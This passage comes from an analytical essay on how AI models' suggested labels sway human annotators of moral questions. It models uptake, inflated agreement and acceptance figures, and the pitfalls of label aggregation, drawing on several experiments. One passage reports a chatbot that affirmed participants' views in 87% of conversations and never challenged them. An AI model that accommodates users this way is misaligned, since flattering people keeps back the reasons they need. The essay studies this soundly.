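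Another item in the experiment suggests that people don't always accept what they can't judge. The figure for BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so most people who didn't understand the item rejected the suggestion. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that worked without suggestions. Participants might have misread the same tables on their own, so the 31% measures how well people review difficult items, not how far the suggestions misled them.

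The chance of a bonus made no clear difference either. If participants had mainly been careless, it should have improved their work, although the bonus was just £0.75 and went only to the most accurate tenth.

### Attitudes and track records

A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures. The more sceptical half rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. These differences remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Participants who hadn't taken the survey behaved more like the favourable half, which suggests that ordinary annotators may tend to accept suggestions.

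Sceptics had an advantage in this experiment because most of the suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven scored figures would have been right on 57% of them, and someone who accepted all seven would have been right on 43%. If a model were right 95% of the time, a sceptic's extra rejections would mostly be mistakes. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that make them better at checking tables. Still, the finding shows that the choice of reviewers can affect the labels even when the questions have definite answers.

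A source's record seems to matter less than one would expect. Participants who began with three wrong figures were no more careful with the other seven than those who began with three correct ones. Three items may be too few to change anyone's opinion, or participants who overlooked the early errors may have had no reason to become suspicious.

Eckman was similarly surprised to find that removing a home from the list had a larger effect in the areas with the most planted errors (27 points) than in those with the fewest (19 points). She had suspected that workers treated the list as an authority, because several told her that they had to trust it when a building was locked or a boundary was unclear. A list full of errors should have lost that authority. Eckman concluded that authority may be the wrong explanation, though she allowed that even the worst lists may not have been bad enough to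 arouse suspicion.

In Landes and colleagues' study, a chatbot that talked nonsense likewise lost people's trust but kept most of its influence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. A reviewer can therefore distrust a model and still leave its label in place.

### Harsh and lenient grades

A grade can be unfair to someone, unlike an emissions figure. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used grades to test whether the direction of an error affects how well people correct it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and told them that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct,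 so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, suggestion from a colleague | Average distance from the fair grade, suggestion from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
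| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers' final grades were further from the fair grade when the suggested grade was too lenient than when it was too harsh, no matter who suggested it. That may be kindness more than anchoring, since many teachers would hesitate to give a student 2 out of 10 even if nobody had suggested 5. The study had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't separate the two explanations.

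Attributing the suggestion to an algorithm made a significant difference only when the grade was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues estimate that it widened the gap by 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages in the table differ by about 14%. For lenient grades, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a similar-sized effect in either direction. However, a test that combined both groups found that the effect of the algorithm label did depend on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

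Goulas and colleagues favour the explanation that teachers let the harsh grade stand because they considered the algorithm competent and, to a lesser extent, responsible for its decisions. The evidence is weak. Teachers rated the grader's qualities after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying a decision already made, and Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. Their account also seems to contradict itself, because they attribute the harsh result to the algorithm label making the grader seem more able, yet report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague for both kinds of error.

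On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and doubted that it was ethically acceptable. Most of their written reservations were that an algorithm would overlook circumstances such as illness or a difficult home life. The extra deference to harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were confident with technology and those who taught humanities, where grading leaves more room for judgment. The result for teachers confident with technology is broadly in line with Beck and colleagues' finding on attitudes. But the differences between groups are uncertain because some of the estimates overlap.

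### Blame and excuses

The teachers' results suggest another possible motive, avoiding blame. A teacher who marks a student down unfairly may be blamed, but one who keeps the suggested grade can say it came from the system. A lenient grade needs no such excuse, so its source would matter less. This explanation would fit the pattern, but Goulas and colleagues did not test it.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Participants treated selfish advice as a partial excuse, punishing people who had received it less than those who had received no advice. They punished people who had ignored advice to be generous the most.

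However, AI advice was no better an excuse than human advice. Punishment didn't depend on the source, and participants held people who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than those who followed a human's. This makes it less likely that the teachers kept the algorithm's harsh grades because an algorithm protects them from blame better than a colleague would, though they may have believed that it does. Leib and colleagues measured how observers assign blame, which doesn't show whether people follow advice to avoid it.

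Unlike teachers, annotators are usually anonymous and seldom meet anyone their labels affect. They are more likely to worry about what the employer will think. If they think the employer trusts the model, they may keep a suggested label to avoid having their work rejected. That would be a sensible precaution and would have little to do with whether the model had persuaded them or whether they trusted it. None of these experiments measured this motive.

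### Reasons and relief

A rationale can influence people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate explanations or no explanation. But Krügel and colleagues found that advice on the footbridge dilemma worked just as well without its argument. They suggest that people follow moral advice because a dilemma is distressing and any recommendation offers a way out.

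Their evidence for this comes from participants who had followed the advice, who rated it and its source on scales from 0 to 6 after giving their verdicts. When the advice included an argument, participants who thought it came from ChatGPT rated the source's moral authority at 2.79 on average, compared with 3.19 among those who thought it came from the moral advisor. Yet the ChatGPT group rated the identically worded advice as more plausible, at 4.31 compared with 3.79. Krügel and colleagues see this as a sign that people decided first and found a justification afterwards.

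Another explanation is that different kinds of people followed ChatGPT's advice and the moral advisor's. People who doubt a chatbot's moral authority may follow its advice only when they find it convincing, whereas some may follow a moral advisor out of respect. Leaving out everyone who rejected the advice would then produce the same pattern even if no one justified their decision after the fact.

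Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice also rated it higher when it came with an argument (4.31) than when it didn't (3.49), but the argument didn't increase the advice's influence on their verdicts. A reviewer who approves of a model's rationale may therefore have accepted the verdict for some other reason.

None of these studies measured relief directly. Tamura and colleagues found that people were more likely to reverse their judgment on a dilemma they found difficult. This would be consistent with people following advice for relief, but an unsure person also has more reason to treat advice as evidence. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting people answer "I can't decide". If people follow advice mainly to avoid choosing, this option gives them another way to do so, and the advice should influence them much less.

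### Which explanations fit moral labels

Saving effort is the best-supported explanation in annotation generally, because Beck and colleagues randomly varied how much work it took to object. It probably applies to moral labels too when a form makes rejecting a suggestion laborious, as Islam and Goldwasser's did, though nobody has varied that work on moral items. The effort of responding can't explain the trolley results, since agreeing and disagreeing took the same number of clicks. The advice may still have saved people the effort of thinking the dilemma through, which would be hard to distinguish from relief.

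The evidence on rationales comes from moral judgments themselves and shows that advice can change people's verdicts without persuading them by argument. Arguments may matter more for labels that need interpretation, such as moral foundations, and in longer exchanges like those with Teng and colleagues' chatbot.

Trust in the source seems to be a weaker reason for accepting suggested labels than its prominence in discussions of AI implies. On moral questions, naming an AI as the source usually made little difference. A reviewer's general attitude to AI could matter, but Beck and colleagues' evidence for this is only a correlation, and it comes from emissions tables rather than moral questions.

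The other three explanations are still guesses for moral labels. Adjustment from a starting value could easily affect ratings on a 100-point scale of wrongness, but a choice between "wrong" and "acceptable" has no values in between to stop at. Evidence and relief could both explain why a verdict without reasons changes minds. To help separate them, researchers could run a moral version of the wheel of fortune experiment. They would label items by tossing a coin, tell annotators this, and see whether the answers still moved. A coin toss carries no evidence about right and wrong, so any remaining shift would need another explanation.

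## What suggestions do to agreement and acceptance figures

How much suggested labels change a dataset's quality figures depends largely on how often reviewers follow them, whatever their reasons. A simple model can illustrate how much of a high agreement or acceptance figure could come from the suggestions alone, though real reviewers behave in more complicated ways.

### A simple model of uptake

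Suppose an annotator sees a suggested label and then judges whether an act is wrong or acceptable. With probability a, the uptake, the annotator adopts the suggestion. Otherwise the annotator answers as they would have done alone, which means "wrong" with probability h. The chance of the answer "wrong" is then:

- a + (1 − a)h if the model suggests "wrong"
- (1 − a)h if the model suggests "acceptable"

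Some people who adopt a suggestion would have given the same answer anyway. If a is the share of people who adopt a suggestion of "wrong" and h is the share who would have answered "wrong" without it, the suggestion changes only a(1 − h) of the answers.

If an act divides people evenly (h = 0.5), uptake is 0.4, and the suggested label is "wrong", the share of annotators who answer "wrong" rises from 50% to 70% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). If five annotators see the suggestion and then decide separately, the chance of a majority for "wrong" rises from 50% to about 84%. The chance that all five agree on either answer rises from about 6% to 17% (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵).

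### Agreement among divided annotators

Suppose a dataset consists entirely of acts that divide people evenly. Without suggestions, two annotators match half the time, and kappa is 0. If the model suggests "wrong" for half of the acts and uptake is 0.4, each annotator gives the suggested label 70% of the time, so two annotators match on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the acts. Both labels are still equally common overall, so chance agreement stays at 50%, and kappa rises to (0.58 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.16.

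For any uptake a, each annotator gives the suggested label with probability (1 + a)/2. Two annotators then match with probability (1 + a²)/2, which makes kappa equal to a². Krippendorff's alpha has the same value in a large dataset. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. At an uptake of 0.4, this is 1 − 0.42/0.5, or 0.16. The result also holds for more than two labels if all are equally common.

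Because the uptake is squared, an uptake of 0.2 gives a kappa of only 0.04, while 0.8 gives 0.64, which many researchers would consider respectable for moral labels. Evenly divided reviewers would need an uptake of about 0.99 to reach the 0.979 that Islam and Goldwasser report. In all these cases, the annotators' unaided views are as divided as before.

Giving several annotators the same suggestions raises their agreement when they are divided, but can lower it when they already mostly agree. Schroeder and colleagues' claim that shared suggestions inherently raise agreement therefore needs a qualification. Suppose 90% of people would call half the acts wrong, and 90% would call the other half acceptable. Their unaided kappa is 0.64. If a coin toss determines each suggestion and uptake is 0.4, kappa falls to 0.39, because some annotators adopt suggestions that contradict the majority view.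 If the suggestions always match the majority view, kappa rises to 0.77. At this uptake, agreement rises only if the suggestions match the majority view on more than 82.5% of the items.

A rise in agreement can be evidence in a model's favour only if the builder knows how much annotators agreed without suggestions, because even random suggestions would have raised agreement on items where they were divided.

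### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Let q be the share of suggestions that people would have matched unaided. The acceptance rate is then

r = a + (1 − a)q

If annotators accept 90% of a model's suggested labels, the share they would have chosen unaided (q) depends on uptake, the rate at which they accept labels they would not have chosen themselves. An uptake of 0.4 gives a q of 83%, and an uptake of 0.8 gives a q of 50%. At 50%, the model predicts people's unaided verdicts no better than a coin flip would. q can't exceed 90% unless some people reject a label because the model suggested it.

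Reporting agreement alongside the acceptance rate still doesn't show how much the suggestions influenced annotators. The table shows four possible datasets with two labels, each suggested equally often. For simplicity, we assume that the same share of annotators would have chosen the suggested label on every item without seeing the suggestion.

| Uptake | Would have matched the suggestion unaided | Kappa without suggestions | Acceptance rate with suggestions | Kappa with suggestions |
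|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 0.44 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1 | 90% | 0.64 |

In every row, each reviewer has a 90% chance of keeping each suggestion, so the reviewed data look the same, including how often all the reviewers agree. But in the top row the suggestions had no influence, and in the bottom row everyone would have chosen the opposite label without them. The bottom row is far-fetched, but the reviewed data can't rule it out. Hiring more reviewers would measure the 90% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct.

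Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a related result about quality control, where a platform has to decide whether to accept a label or pay for another check. In their example, an annotator who likes long answers picks the longer but worse of two chatbot answers, and two judges with the same preference approve the label. The judges might have approved it whether or not it was right, so their approvals are not independent confirmation. Yang and colleagues show that when a correct label and a shared bias make the same approvals equally likely, further approvals can't distinguish the two. Asking someone for a new label can distinguish them under some conditions. The framework assumes that each item has a correct label, but telling shared influence from shared judgment is just as difficult for contested moral items.

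### Estimating uptake from opposite advice

To estimate uptake, researchers can show opposite suggestions to two similar groups. The share choosing a given label is a + (1 − a)h in the group shown that label and (1 − a)h in the group shown the opposite one, so the difference is the uptake, a, whatever the value of h. In the follow-up experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 70% of participants approved of pushing the stranger off the footbridge after ChatGPT's argument in favour, and 27% after its argument against, which gives an uptake of 0.43. If h is the share who would approve of the push unaided, then 0.57h = 0.27, so h is about 0.47.

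In the other three pairs of groups in the follow-up, uptake was between 0.54 and 0.59, and h was between 0.42 and 0.50. Uptake was probably lower among all participants, including those the researchers excluded.

The implied h gives a way to test the model's assumption that both suggestions pull equally hard. If they do, about 47% of similar people given no advice should approve of the push. The experiment had no such group, and other studies give very different baselines. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), 70,000 website visitors judged three trolley dilemmas unaided, and the average approval of the push across countries was 51%. But Ikeda found only 22.5% in Japan.

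The Japanese figure is hard to apply to Krügel and colleagues' American participants, because 27% of them approved even after advice against the push. A baseline of 22.5% would mean that the advice had backfired. Awad and colleagues also found that approval of such sacrifices was relatively low in Japan and relatively high in the United States. Their 51% is close to the implied 47%, but their participants may not be comparable. They estimate that a third were young, college-educated men, and they note that younger generations are more accepting of this kind of sacrifice, whereas the average age in the follow-up was about 45. Krügel and colleagues cite Awad and colleagues to support their claim that most people reject the push, although the 51% hardly shows that.

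The estimated uptake of the advice depends heavily on the baseline. If 51% would have approved unaided, uptake was roughly equal, at 0.39 for the advice to push and 0.47 for the advice not to. If only 35% would have approved, uptake was more than twice as high for the advice to push (0.54) as for the advice not to (0.23). The existing baselines don't settle whether the two kinds of advice were equally influential.

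Fortunately, the estimate of 0.43 remains useful even if the pull is unequal. Advice to push can change only the answers of people who would have rejected the push, and advice not to push can change only the answers of people who would have approved. If b is the uptake of the advice to push and c is the uptake of the advice not to, the difference between the groups is

b(1 − h) + ch

This is an average of the two uptakes, weighted by how many people's answers each piece of advice could change. If one piece of advice sways people more than the other, the estimate of h becomes unreliable, and so does any claim about what people would have said on their own.

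For the same reason, advice can shift choices more in one direction than the other even when people are equally likely to follow both. In Ikeda's surgeon task, advice for the more experienced woman had little effect, unlike advice for the less experienced man. Ikeda suggests that stereotypes are hard to overcome. But only 21.6% chose the man without advice. If advice in either direction switched 40% of the people who would otherwise have chosen differently, advice for the man would raise his share by about 31 percentage points, and advice for the woman would lower it by about 9. With a little over 100 people in each group, a fall of 9 points would be easy to miss.

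Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, did include a control group. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to judge 18 dilemmas alone, after hearing what they believed was an AI, or after hearing a group of actors posing as participants. But on the 12 dilemmas that counted, the advice always contradicted the control group's usual answer, so the experiment tested only whether advice moves people away from that answer. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI influenced people more when it gave reasons, unlike the chatbots in the studies by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues. This is hard to assess because they describe their measure as the distance from answers based on the control group, yet interpret a small distance as conformity to advice that contradicted that group. They also report average distances rather than the share of people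 who followed the advice, so their results can't provide a value for a.

### Uptake that varies between people and items

The model gives every annotator the same uptake on every item, which is surely wrong. Differences between annotators affect average kappa less than differences between items. Suppose that people are evenly divided on every act and the average uptake is 0.4. If half the annotators never adopt suggestions and the other half have an uptake of 0.8, the average kappa for randomly chosen pairs is 0.16, the same as with uniform uptake. But if every annotator has an uptake of 0 on half the items and 0.8 on the rest, kappa doubles to 0.32, because the annotators now adopt suggestions on the same items.

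Uptake seems to vary between items. Ikeda detected an effect on the switch dilemma, where opinion was evenly split, but not on the footbridge dilemma, where it was lopsided. If suggestions generally have the most influence where people are most divided, they will raise agreement most on the items that had the least. Two dilemmas are too few to establish that pattern.

Ikeda also found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about finding decisions difficult and reconsidering them later were more likely to have changed their answer because of the advice. Trust in AI made no significant difference. However, the study measured change by asking participants what they would have chosen without the advice, and the first experiment by Krügel and colleagues showed that people answer this question inaccurately. Indecisive people may follow advice more often, or they may only be more willing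 to admit it.

The acceptance formula has a related problem. A suggestion can only change the answers of annotators who would otherwise have disagreed with it, so the relevant uptake is the rate among those annotators. If they hold firmer views than average, the uptake measured across all annotators will overstate how many labels the suggestions changed.

### Majority labels

Many datasets publish only the majority label, and using majority labels in the same formulas can badly overstate uptake. In the example with five annotators, the chance of a majority for "wrong" rose from 50% to 84%. Treating those percentages as rates of individual answers gives an uptake of about 0.67, when the true value is 0.4.

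The same thing happens with real data. Schroeder and colleagues' majority votes matched 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81–87% with them, which gives an uptake between 0.68 and 0.78 under the acceptance formula. The rough estimates of individual votes given earlier put uptake somewhere between 0.24 and 0.69.

Adding annotators can make a majority label more sensitive to suggestions. On an evenly divided item, 101 annotators with an uptake of only 0.1 will produce a majority for the suggested label about 84% of the time, as often as five annotators with an uptake of 0.4. The larger group averages out random variation that would otherwise hide a small, consistent effect. On a lopsided item, a large group protects well against suggestions. If only 10% of people would choose the suggested label unaided, uptake has to exceed 0.44 before most annotators can be expected to choose it.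 Majority labels therefore exaggerate the influence of suggestions on close questions and can conceal it on others.

### Methods that pool annotators

Some researchers replace the majority vote with a statistical method that gives reliable annotators more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known of these methods to estimate how often each person who compiled patient records made mistakes, without knowing the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

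Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1 and the other chooses category 2. Category 2 is four times as common, and the two who chose category 1 often give that label to items that belong in category 2. For each category, the method multiplies how common it is by the probability that each annotator would give the observed answer if that category were correct:

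- Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has a probability of 0.0768/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 89%, although it lost the vote.

Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the annotators err independently given the true label. A shared suggestion breaks this assumption in a way the method can't detect. In the dataset of evenly divisive acts, each annotator gives the suggested label 70% of the time, independently of the others. Annotators who could each identify a true label with 70% accuracy would produce the same data. Because the method has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, it will estimate that each of them is 70% accurate. When five of them label an act "wrong", it will calculate the probability that the act is wrong as 0.7⁵/(0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 99%, although half of all people would disagree.

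If uptake differs between annotators, the method gives the highest accuracy estimates to those who defer most. Someone with an uptake of 0.8 gives the suggested label 90% of the time and gets an estimated accuracy of 90%. Someone who ignores the suggestions matches them half the time and gets 50%. Passonneau and Carpenter show that answers unrelated to the estimated truth have no effect on the result. This is useful for removing the influence of careless annotators, but here it would discard the answers of the only person who judged the acts independently.

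Real annotators also share views of their own, so the estimated truth would usually reflect both those views and the suggestions. The method can't separate the two, and researchers already use it on moral data. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a version of it to more than 250,000 annotations of moral foundations in tweets, news and Reddit comments. They treated each language model as another annotator and found that the models typically ranked among the top quarter. The human labels came from existing corpora, such as the hand-labelled Twitter corpus, so suggested labels don't explain the models' ranking. On a pre-annotated dataset, the same procedure could be seriously misleading. If reviewers were evenly divided, the model that wrote the suggestions would appear to be 100% accurate.

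Adding annotators doesn't solve this problem either. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) studied panels of language models that judge the same item. They prove that methods that assume independence can keep making a fixed share of avoidable errors however large the panel grows, even if every judge is better than chance. In one three-judge example, such a method assigns almost all the probability to the wrong label despite using the correct error rates for each judge. Their alternative also models how the judges' votes depend on each other, and it outperformed the older methods on three real datasets. But it needs some way to distinguish agreement about the right answer from agreement for other reasons, and the reviewed labels in the table above don't provide one.

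Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare imperfect diagnostic tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients who each took four related blood tests and one unrelated culture test. The culture test almost never gave a false positive. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients. An analysis that treated all five tests as independent underestimated the culture test's specificity (the share of uninfected patients who test negative), and its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of the simulations. Presumably, when all four blood tests missed an infection, the analysis counted the culture test's correct positive as a false one.

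Allowing the blood tests to be correlated in infected patients raised the estimate from 8.3% to 96.9%. That correction required knowing which tests were related and having one, the culture test, that was independent of them. If every annotator has seen the same suggested label, the dataset has no comparably independent annotation.

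## Whether a shifted moral label is a worse one

Suggested labels can improve a dataset's labels even while making its agreement figures misleading. In the German opinion study, correct suggestions brought the students' labels closer to the experts'. Contested moral items have no expert standard to compare against, so a shift is harder to judge. It may make the labels a less accurate record of what people think, or it may reflect better thinking. If it does both, whether the shifted labels are worse depends on what the data is used for.

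### Suggestions as contamination

Anyone who publishes a dataset of human moral judgments is making a claim about what people think, which can be false even if every label is wise. If a pollster told respondents that lying to spare a friend's feelings is acceptable and then asked for their opinion, the answers wouldn't be a valid measure of public opinion, even if such lies are acceptable. Showing annotators the same suggested label biases a dataset in the same way. It does the most harm on contested items, where the data should record disagreement.

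The harm depends partly on how much models' verdicts differ from people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* measured this on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters had posted 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as commenters had posted, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts from models and people.

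Among individual models, OpenAI's came closest to the commenters, with shares that differed by 0.23 to 0.25 on average. The difference was 0.22 for a panel that mixed answers from different models. The models mostly agreed with the commenters when nearly all commenters agreed with each other, but the gap grew to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel when commenters split almost evenly. On these evenly split dilemmas, even the best models often favoured a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

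Some of this gap is noise, since two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average. The models are now old, and they judged rewritten versions of the posts, which may have lost details that mattered to the commenters. The commenters could read earlier replies on the public forum before posting, so their verdicts may not be fully independent. The true size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but noise can't account for most of it.

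A better model wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose that, on dilemmas where people are evenly divided, a model matched them perfectly by suggesting each verdict half the time. Annotators would see only one verdict per dilemma, and with an uptake of 0.4, 70% of them would choose it. These errors would cancel out across many dilemmas, but the labels on each dilemma would show a majority that didn't exist. If the model instead suggested "acceptable" 84% of the time, as a gap of 0.34 in that direction implies, the overall share of "acceptable" answers would also rise, from 50% to about 64%.

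A model's suggested label can even depend on details that have nothing to do with morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". If every annotator sees the same suggestion, they may come to share an opinion that resulted from the formatting.

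On a rating scale, a model's ratings can correlate strongly with people's and still be shifted, so checking only the correlation might miss the shift. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison between two older OpenAI models and 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Suggestions like these would push annotators towards the ends of the scale.

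### Matching verdicts with different reasons

The three leading models that Machidon and colleagues tested, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. On those items, a suggestion would mainly move dissenters toward the majority. That would harm a dataset meant to preserve disagreement, but it would matter little for one that includes only majority labels.

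The models differed from the annotators more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, someone says they don't have to pay a toll because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The models seem to have judged the theft instead of the excuse. Across all the items about excuses, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57.0%).

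However, people also disagree with each other about reasons. When annotators and models explained why an everyday act was wrong, a model's principles overlapped with an annotator's by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.42 between two annotators. By that measure, a model's reasons differed from an annotator's only slightly more than another annotator's did.

The overlap among the leading models, which averaged 0.69, is more worrying. They departed from human reasoning in consistent ways, citing respect more often than the annotators did (25.7% of mentions, compared with 18.4%) and promises and truthfulness less often. A model's unusual emphasis can affect everyone who sees its rationale, while an individual annotator's affects only their own labels. The human data are limited because they come from five people with a broadly Central European background.

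*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found a similar narrowing in the values that people and models cited to explain their verdicts. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions in the models' rationales, but only 35.2% in the commenters'. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models differed mainly in how rarely they cited less common values. Reviewers may not add the missing values, judging by how seldom workers added anything to GPT-4's lists for ValuePrism.

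However, the researchers used models to measure the values. They extracted them with Kaleido, which was trained on GPT-4's entries, and GPT-4o-mini named the groups of values before five people revised them. These tools may sort a model's tidy rationales into fewer categories than they do Reddit comments, which would exaggerate the difference.

The researchers also had models reason from values that commenters had cited on similar topics, which reduced the average gap in verdicts from 22 percentage points to 8. Suggestions therefore don't have to be so uniform. But the method needs people's own reasons to start with, so it can't replace collecting them.

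One fair defense of model suggestions is that no label is free of influence. Instructions, examples and the order of the items all affect annotators who work without them, and some of these affect everyone in the same way. But written instructions apply to the whole dataset, and readers can inspect them. The model makes a separate suggestion for each item, so nobody can tell how a suggestion influenced a particular label without knowing what the model proposed and what people would otherwise have chosen.

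### Suggestions as an aid to reflection

An annotator's first reaction may not deserve this much protection. The philosopher John Rawls thought moral theory should start from considered judgments, made in conditions that let people use their moral abilities without distortion. People then revise these judgments and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. An encyclopedia article, *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives examples of judgments to discard at the start: those that change over time, those held with little confidence, and those made while distraught. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that people readily reject judgments they know to rest on bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest.

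A hurried annotator's answer can fail these tests even without a model's suggestion. Suppose a friend asks for an honest opinion of a business plan before investing their savings in it. An annotator who thinks only about the friend's feelings may call a reassuring lie acceptable. If a model's rationale mentions the savings, the annotator can consider them too. If the annotator then changes the label and would stand by the change the next day, the new label is better evidence of what they think than the old one.

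Annotators who shift towards a model's labels can also shift towards those of more experienced people. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had people and models decide whether 150 German passages were moralising, defined as using moral values to support a demand. Two student assistants said yes to 23–24% of the passages, three more experienced researchers to an average of 38%, and the models to 59%. Nobody saw suggestions, but if the students had seen the models' answers and adopted them 40% of the time, their rate would have risen to about 38%, the same as the researchers' average.

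That wouldn't show that they had picked the same passages as the experts, and if they had accepted more of the suggestions, they would have gone past the experts' rate. The correct rate is also unclear. Under the corpus's own labels, which people had reviewed over several rounds, 73 of the 150 passages (49%) were moralising.

### Ratings of models' moral advice

The case for assistance would be stronger if models gave good moral advice, and people who don't know that the advice came from a model often think it is good. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. But undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a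 published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to the model's style.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. They gave the model a sample of his writing so that the styles would match. People who didn't know the source rated the two about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time when they saw both. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, too close to half to establish a preference. Scientific American reports a larger study in which 900 evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and more correct than Appiah's.

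These results suggest a model could plausibly offer a reviewer a useful consideration. But they measure how good the advice seems, not whether anyone judged better after reading it. People can also admire advice without following it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found this with a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They rated the chatbot as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but average donations were similar: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice. The differences weren't statistically significant, though the study could have missed a difference of a few pounds.

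This is a useful counterexample to the large shifts in the trolley experiments, but it may not apply to pre-annotation. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the person it was talking to. In pre-annotation, the model answers without any information about the reviewer, so reviewers would presumably have seen £97.

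The chatbot also affirmed what the participant had in mind in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. An adviser like this may do little to distort people's views, but it won't often raise reasons against them.

### Whether the reasons do the work

Krügel and colleagues found that a recommendation on the footbridge dilemma moved people about as much without an argument as with one. If suggestions improve judgment by supplying considerations people missed, suggestions with reasons should have more influence than bare verdicts.

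A bare verdict might still be informative, as a wise friend's opinion is. But participants who followed ChatGPT's bare verdict rated its moral authority at only 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 6, so they don't seem to have regarded it as a wise friend. Groups given opposite advice also both followed it, so if the dilemma has a right answer, at most one group can have moved closer to it.

But the footbridge is an unfavourable test for the reflection argument. Everyone can see the five lives and the man who would have to die, so reasons add little. They may matter more when an item contains a fact that people easily overlook, like the friend's savings, but nobody has yet shown this for moral labels.

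Stability, which Rawls wanted in moral judgments, isn't enough to settle whether a shifted label is worse, because persuasion can produce a stable view as well as reflection can. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment argued against both high and low ratings, so any lasting change would show only that the chatbot was persuasive. A better test would be whether people keep their new view after hearing a good argument for the other side.

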